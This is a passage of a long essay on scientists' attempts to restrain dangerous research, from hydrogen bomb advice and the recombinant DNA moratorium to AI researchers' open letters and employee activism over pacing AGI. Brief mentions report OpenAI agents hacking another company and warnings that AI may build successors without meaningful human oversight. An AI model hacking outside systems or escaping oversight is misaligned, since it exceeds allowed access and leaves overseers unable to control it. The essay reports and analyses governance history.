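Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made American restraint conditional on the Soviet response. They proposed that America invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors. The violator would already have a working device by then, but they believed America's fission bombs made that risk tolerable.

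The same report recommended more effort on battlefield weapons and supported work on more efficient fission bombs, so the committee wasn't opposed to nuclear weapons in general. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded at a later security hearing that the majority's statement had opposed the hydrogen bomb programme itself, not just its pace.

The Commission decided the question was too large for it to settle and passed it to Truman. Other scientists, notably Teller and Lawrence, were lobbying for the bomb. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it. Vinge later made a similar argument about the singularity. On 31 January 1950, after his advisers told him the Soviet Union could also build a hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered the work to continue. America tested its first full-scale hydrogen device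 in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's two weapons laboratories, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, because America might have been safe if it had waited, as York thought, even if Stalin had not done the same. Nobody put the proposed pledge to the Soviet government, so it is not known how it would have responded.

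### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear dangers. The first took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Participants came as individuals, so they could explore ideas that officials weren't ready to propose, and many also advised their governments.

A ban on nuclear tests was hard to agree on partly because underground explosions can resemble earthquakes. America wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", to reduce the number of visits needed. Within months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three. But he would allow only two or three inspections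 a year, and the Americans wouldn't go below seven. The treaty of August 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect them from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

The idea of an epistemic community, which the political scientists Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler developed in 1992, helps explain how such meetings could matter. Haas defined it as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. When leaders are unsure how a technical problem works, they turn to experts, who can then influence what the leaders think is in their country's interest. Adler argued that a group of American strategists and scientists did this for nuclear arms control. They worked out why two enemies might both gain from limiting their weapons, some entered government under President Kennedy,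 and their ideas reached Soviet experts partly through Pugwash. His main example was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

A sceptic would say that the governments acted on interests they already had. By 1963 both superpowers had completed large series of atmospheric tests and could continue underground. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, the public feared fallout, and a ban might make it harder for other countries to develop bombs. Both superpowers tested more after the treaty than before it. The final agreement didn't include the black boxes that scientists had worked on together. And the American government overruled physicists in 1945 and 1949 when they advised against something it wanted.

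The sceptical reading explains the treaty's timing and limits well, but it explains less about how governments came to see their interests as they did. Fear of fallout, for example, grew partly because scientists had measured radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. Leaders also needed experts to tell them which tests they could detect. The physicists seem to have had most influence where governments were uncertain and would have to give up little in an agreement.

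An AGI society could reasonably hope for that kind of influence if its members agreed more than AI researchers currently do. But Pugwash dealt with weapons that governments already had. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to come before anyone built it, so it would more closely resemble what Szilard attempted in 1939 and what the General Advisory Committee recommended in 1949.

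## Biologists and their moratoria

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop doing certain genetic experiments. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for the appeal since Szilard's campaign for secrecy in 1939. Szilard failed, but the biologists succeeded, and scientists have since tried to arrange similar pauses in research on bird flu, human embryos and mirror life. In 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar, the California conference centre the biologists had used, to agree on principles for their own field.

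### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. By the early 1970s, they could cut DNA at chosen points and splice a foreign gene into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the objection at first, but he abandoned the experiment a few months later, after talking to colleagues.

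Two years later, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E. coli* new genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Worried biologists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg for advice. The result was the Berg letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already have
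- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria

The letter asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA, and it described the risk as "potential rather than demonstrated". It called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew roughly when the moratorium would be reviewed. Cohen and Boyer both signed. Unlike Szilard, who had asked better-placed physicists to give something up, these signatories were giving up experiments they were among the best able to do.

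Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach was discovered.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the seven-month-old moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed both the pause and any declaration by the meeting. Most participants accepted a compromise that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out this compromise.

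| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be tiny | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to cause more disease or upset ecosystems | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating a harmful organism | Negative air pressure, gloves, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
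| High | Possibly severe harm to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Researchers were still expected to put off three kinds of experiment: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The weakened bacteria did the most to make the compromise possible. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes a French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could learn the real hazards without experimenting and taking some minimal risk. Goertzel makes much the same argument about AGI. The biologists responded by experimenting on organisms that would probably die if they escaped.

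In June 1976 Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the compromise into detailed guidelines. The guidelines required one grade of weakened *E. coli* to be so fragile that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre. About 100 would therefore survive a 10-millilitre spill, and about 100,000 would survive a 10-litre spill, which helps explain why the biologists worried about volume.

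The guidelines weren't law. Congress considered twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. But the NIH could withdraw its grants, and other federal agencies made the researchers they funded follow the same rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies complied voluntarily.

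Within a year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by copying the rat insulin gene with a carrier molecule that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the result, repeated the work with an approved carrier and announced their success in May 1977 without mentioning the first attempt. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that autumn that the researchers had admitted a violation, and that other scientists were asking how they had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer. Competitors can make good monitors because they know how long the work should take, though in this case they raised questions only after the work was finished.

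As experiments continued without harming anyone, the NIH relaxed the rules. It revised them at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which was used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. By then David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, had co-sponsored a proposal to make all the rules voluntary. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

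### Why it held

In 1974, only a few groups could do the recombinant DNA experiments covered by the moratorium, and most depended on the same funder. The moratorium was short and left researchers free to do nearly everything else in molecular biology. Those who complied lost a few months on some projects, but defying it would have put their grants and reputations at risk.

When the biologists met at Asilomar, money hadn't yet divided the field much, but Stanford and the University of California had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), reports that one of the conference's organisers knew about the application and kept quiet because he feared people would think the scientists wanted safety rules only so that they could get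 back to work and profit. The patent eventually earned about $255 million. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and Congress encouraged universities to patent discoveries made with public money. Researchers then had more reason to hide their work from one another, and the newspaper doubts that anyone could repeat Asilomar today.

The biologists' openness about the risks of their work led to years of public argument. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council held heated hearings on research at local universities, and opponents elsewhere went to court. Fredrickson thought scientists had endangered their freedom by restricting themselves. An AGI society that announced a danger would similarly lose control of the discussion, but public pressure might help if the society wanted to slow development.

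### Weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Baltimore told the Asilomar meeting that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and that the meeting wasn't designed to deal with biological warfare. According to Cobb, one working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out of their statement because participants disagreed about whether scientists should declare any research off limits. Berg proposed saying, more vaguely, that some experiments shouldn't be done with the containment then available, and most participants accepted this.

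The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). But it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was violating it.

According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet Union began a new weapons programme in about 1972 to genetically engineer bacteria and viruses that would be more useful in war than natural strains. In April 1974, three months before the Berg letter, the government created Biopreparat, an agency that hid weapons research behind civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years. Together with the defence ministry's own plants, it could produce agents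 such as plague, anthrax and smallpox by the hundreds of tons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had violated the convention.

Soviet biology was far behind the West's in the early 1970s, so its weapons scientists may not have been able to do the forbidden experiments during the seven-month moratorium. But the episode shows how little a voluntary stop can reveal about a secret programme. Three respected Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and concealed their links to weapons work, according to South Seattle Emerald. Zilinskas writes that Soviet biologists themselves used the promise of weapons to get genetic engineering established in their country, so the generals did not have to force it on them.

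Discussing weapons at Asilomar probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet weapons programme. In 1980 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention confirmed that it covered recombinant DNA, and the programme continued anyway. Much of what outsiders later learned about it came from scientists who defected or talked after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Asilomar participants could agree on laboratory safety because they all wanted it, but they had no way to stop a government from developing weapons.

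### Bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That year two research groups made H5N1 viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it adapted. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with a human flu virus. Both groups argued that the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that someone would release such a virus, by accident or on purpose.

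In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in research that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They extended it to a year, and nobody is known to have broken it. As in 1974, the signatories included the leading researchers in a small field. But Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups had already done their experiments, and the journals published both papers in full during the pause, after the board changed its mind. The pause gave officials time to write rules for future experiments, but it didn't keep the methods secret.

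The American government imposed the next moratorium itself. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, it paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause did not apply to foreign laboratories, or to private ones that took no federal money. The NIH initially halted 21 projects and later let about half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when a government panel began reviewing such proposals one by one.

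President Trump went further in May 2025 and ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight. He suspended funding elsewhere until officials had written a new policy, but they missed the order's 120-day deadline. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and researchers complained that nobody had clearly defined "dangerous". Defining the forbidden work had been easier in 1974, when the people who drew up the list did the experiments themselves.

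### Edited embryos

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to every later generation. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that came into use in 2012 and 2013, made such changes much cheaper and easier. *Trust in Science* points out that the debate that followed, like the one in the 1970s, moved from informal talks to a published appeal and then a conference. Baltimore chaired this summit, held in Washington in December 2015. Its statement said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Laboratory research could continue.

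The summit had no way to enforce its statement. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. This was another case of the unilateralist's curse, since nearly every other scientist in the field had judged the step premature. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none spoke out publicly.

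In December 2019, after the gene-edited babies had been born, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. More than 70 countries prohibit the practice. In America, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications for trials.

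In May 2025 two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. This is about as close as biology comes to what an AGI society might do. The societies represent many of the people with the relevant skills. Their members mostly treat patients who are already alive, so they lose little by giving up embryo editing and might suffer if a scandal discredited the whole field. AGI researchers, by contrast, would have to give up their main work.

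The call didn't stop new companies from entering the field. Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Manhattan Genomics has similar aims. Both say they are still researching and aren't yet trying to create babies. But investors will eventually expect a product, and a company that can't sell one in America could look for a country with looser rules.

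### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might miss it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

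In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they were safe. They also asked funders not to support the work. Creating one was probably at least a decade away. Some of the scientists had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who dropped her project.

Discussion continued at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which research to ban. Mirror-image proteins can make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they can't reproduce. But a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce and would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell. If only the final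 step were banned, researchers could still get most of the way to a mirror cell. Banning every earlier step as well would prevent this but hold back some medical research.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so the moratorium does not require anyone to shut down a laboratory or write off an investment. That makes it easy to keep for now, but it is also largely untested. It will become harder to keep if the intermediate steps succeed and the final one looks easy.

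The same is true of superintelligence, though developers are paid for the intermediate steps. The difference between an AI system that helps with research and one that could set off an intelligence explosion is less clear than the difference between a mirror protein and a cell that can multiply.

### How AGI compares

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Bird flu in 2012 | Embryo editing | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
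|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable actors** | A few groups | A few high-security laboratories | Many fertility and gene-editing teams | None yet | A few frontier developers, with others catching up |
| **Cost of doing it** | Low | Moderate | Low | Unknown, probably high | Very high, but falling for any given capability |
| **Profit** | Large but years away | Very little | Possible, with companies forming | Little from cells, some from molecules | Large and immediate |
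| **Visibility** | High in open science, low in weapons work | Fairly high | Low until a birth | Fairly high so far | High for data centres, low for methods |
| **Military value** | High | Some | Little for decades | Little, since it would threaten its owner | High |

Advanced AI looks most like recombinant DNA in the number of actors involved. Only a few organisations would need to agree to a moratorium on frontier development, at least at first. But the NIH could discipline biologists because it funded them and didn't depend on their experiments for income. Frontier developers depend mainly on investors and customers, who want the product. A government could take over the NIH's role, but it would have to use laws or control over computing power because it couldn't just cut off grants.

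High cost also helps expose breaches. He Jiankui needed only a small team and willing couples, whereas a frontier training run needs a data centre that outsiders can see, though they may not know what its owner is doing inside. Biologists learned of breaches from suspicious competitors and from people who had worked on secret programmes, and an agreement on AI would probably need both kinds of informant.

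The biologists' record is more discouraging where profit or military value is at stake. Researchers had little money to lose when they paused work on recombinant DNA and bird flu, and the restraint on embryo editing is coming under more pressure as companies form. Recombinant DNA was also the case in which a government most clearly saw a military advantage, and that government pursued it in secret regardless of what its scientists had agreed abroad. A government might treat superintelligence more like a mirror bacterium if it believed that either one would harm its maker too. But it would have to believe this before there was a superintelligence to observe, and many AI researchers don't believe it.

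The moratoria were also much shorter than prevention would require. Researchers kept the recombinant DNA stop for seven months and the bird flu pause for a year, and the American funding pause lasted about three years. These precedents are encouraging for a short delay, particularly if researchers have a definite problem to solve in the meantime, as they did with weakened bacteria. The embryo norm has lasted longer, with one publicly known breach in its first decade. That is a good record when a breach leads to the birth of three children, but one breach could defeat the purpose of an agreement on superintelligence.

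## AI researchers' panels, principles and open letters

AI researchers have tried every means open to a scientific society. They have given expert advice, met to agree on principles, set rules for members and papers, and refused to work. They have also appealed to governments and the public, as the biologists did in 1974. Refusing to work, or threatening to, has had the clearest effect on companies, but nobody has yet used either to slow AI development.

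### Two meetings at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Dietterich. None of them is now on the AGI Society's board. The participants met at Asilomar in late February 2009, days before AGI-09.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. They had chosen Asilomar partly because the biologists had met there, but thought the two situations had little else in common. The biologists had faced urgent decisions in a fast-moving field, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress disappointing. Some panellists wanted more research into what an intelligence explosion would involve and how likely it was. The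 group that studied the subject also suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

The 2009 report, the first advice on a singularity from the field's main learned society, was mostly reassuring, though the panel foresaw some dangers, such as malware that could learn. About five years later, in a talk called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman said that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. A society's advice depends on the accuracy of its members' forecasts, and a government that had planned around the 2009 report would soon have had to revise its plans.

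The second meeting went further. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to Asilomar and drew up 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Three of them bear directly on a singularity:

- Teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.
- Developers must apply strict safety and control measures to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.
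- Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk all signed. The first of these principles is close to the advice Armstrong and colleagues drew from their race model. But the principles don't define what counts as cutting corners or as a strict measure, and they assign no one to check compliance. It is hard to identify a decision that any company changed because of them. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and had warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

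### Advice from a divided field

AAAI published a second panel report in March 2025, with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Most (82%) thought that AGI should be publicly owned if a private company developed it, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until researchers could fully control such systems. A society that represented these views would have to advise against a moratorium and recommend public ownership, which companies are unlikely to accept voluntarily.

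The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a newer body led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments there. Calling for a delay would conflict with the AGI Society's purpose, but not with this association's. Like the Society, though, it can only hold meetings and publish recommendations.

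### Rules for members and for papers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest learned society in computing. In its 2018 code of ethics, it asks members to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing them as the system evolves, or not deploy it. This is close to a rule for frontier models, but the ACM can do no more than expel a member who ignores the code.

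The code may not have much influence on people who read it, either. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants told to consider the ACM code made much the same choices as those who hadn't seen it. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a code could still be useful in teaching or give a worried employee something to cite. But the result gives an AGI society little reason to expect much from writing its own code of ethics.

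Conferences have a stronger sanction because they can reject papers, and a paper at a leading conference can make a young researcher's career. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harm to society. Researchers doing theoretical work could state that they foresaw none. The following year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible harms.

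OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, shows how little the rule could do. The paper complied fully, with a long section on misuse, bias and energy consumption. But by the time NeurIPS gave it a best-paper award in December 2020, the paper had been online for six months and outside developers had been using the model since June. A conference judges finished research and has no say over what a company does with the results.

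Withholding the work itself has been no easier. In 2019 OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-2, in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University trained their own version and published it before OpenAI had finished. Szilard had the same problem with Joliot, although he knew which laboratories he had to persuade.

### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

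Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* describes this pause as "largely ignored". Musk set up his own AI company in the same month as the letter, and Google and Anthropic both released rivals to GPT-4 within a year. The letter did draw attention to the issue, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety that November, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have made governments address the subject anyway. The biologists' letter of 1974 had worked better partly because its signatories were giving up their own experiments, whereas most of the 2023 signatories were asking somebody else to stop.

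The institute tried again in October 2025 with the call to prohibit superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio supported. More than 800 people had signed when it was released, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. In an accompanying poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), only two signatories were current employees of OpenAI or Anthropic.

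Nine months later, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a different appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate until no one could understand or control the results. They noted each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

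The AI workers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) interviewed a policy analyst who said that many of them wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 of 1,134, were anonymous, even though the request was mild.

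*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an early count that found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind (1.9%). Musk's company was notably absent. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and covered every kind of job, so the share among senior researchers was probably much higher.

Anthropic endorsed the petition. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help the government build the means to do so. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the company had helped shape the wording. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reports that Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

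Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, thought the petition understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it had to be, so that people who wanted to prepare for a slowdown could sign without agreeing on whether one was necessary.

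The signature counts support thezvi. Two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a call for prohibition, and about 900 signed a call for preparation. The hacking incident happened between the two calls, so the milder wording can't explain the whole difference. But an AGI society that wanted signatures from the people who build frontier systems would probably have to ask for something similarly modest.

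The signatures may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In the assurance game described earlier, each developer holds back only if it expects the other to, so it helps if rivals see one another's chief scientists admit to the same worry. But signing is easy, and a chief scientist who wants the option of slowing down may never agree that the time has come to use it.

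The American government hasn't granted the request. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Trump chose a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies can examine models before release. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding AI regulation. The companies made some commitments in September, but by then their executives had other reasons to act, including further incidents and pressure from their staff.

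### Tools that researchers could build

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that scientists should start work on the missing tools without waiting for a government to ask. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Their concern is military AI, and they think a focus on superintelligence does little to address the immediate dangers of military AI.

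Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear agreements were possible because inspectors could measure something physical and experts on both sides could check the measurement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors detected neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI model will do something catastrophic. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Diplomats can't provide that evidence, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to define the capabilities that an agreement would forbid and to develop tamper-resistant ways of monitoring computing power. They cite Pugwash as a model for the meetings between specialists this would require.

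Fujimoto and Benz accept that good tools might not be enough. Biologists and diplomats have failed for decades to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because so much biology has both civilian and military uses, and software may pose an even harder problem. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz also propose limiting computing power only for military systems, to avoid holding back civilian work. But an intelligence explosion would more likely begin in a commercial data centre, where the same limits would meet much more resistance.

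Even so, this is a promising use of a scientific society's meetings and journals. It needs expertise that governments lack, and researchers who disagree about whether to slow down can still work on it together.

### When employees refuse

A letter from Google employees in 2018 changed a large company's conduct more directly than any earlier panel or code of ethics had. More than 4,000 employees signed it to oppose Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

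The Pentagon continued with other contractors, however, and Google's restraint didn't last. In 2024 the company fired employees who had protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Google signed that contract despite an open letter early that year, in which hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI tried to stop the government from playing their companies off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October over its military work, concluded that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike.

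OpenAI's staff used their power much more forcefully in November 2023, but for a different purpose. The company's board, which had a duty to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit, dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

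This was close to the conditional commitment that could make a strike work, since almost everyone threatened to leave together. But it was unusually easy to organise, because the employees had another employer waiting and the crisis threatened a deal, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which many of them were about to sell shares. A strike to slow AI development would go against the strikers' financial interests, because a long halt could greatly reduce the value of their shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

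Employees have also influenced OpenAI's politics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, also attributes his decision to employees. Researchers told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an Illinois bill on transparency and a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to public hostility to AI. The dropped donation is therefore clearer evidence of employees' influence than the company's support for the bills.

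On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that the accusations now seem false and that the company wanted to make an example of somebody.

The Irish Times reports that after Coxon's resignation, staff at several companies urged executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. The executives worried that agreeing with rivals to pause might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from jointly restricting output.

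Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees could get round this, because American law gives unions more freedom to negotiate with each other than it gives companies. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise build one first. An employees' group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic to refuse the same work, and if both refused, neither company would need to fear the other. The post says that this might be on the border of legality, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model. But it is the most specific proposal so far for using researchers' labour to coordinate development, and it wouldn't require every researcher in the world to join.

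### Whether automation takes the power away

Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, studied activism among AI researchers in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed its successes, including the Maven campaign, to a shared culture and to strong bargaining power, which came from high demand for a limited supply of skilled people. Both could weaken, since researchers are harder to organise when they disagree about the danger and lose bargaining power if companies can find substitutes for them.

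Researchers have become scarcer since then, at least at the top. Curi reports that competition for elite researchers raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. But AI systems are now possible substitutes for the researchers who build them.

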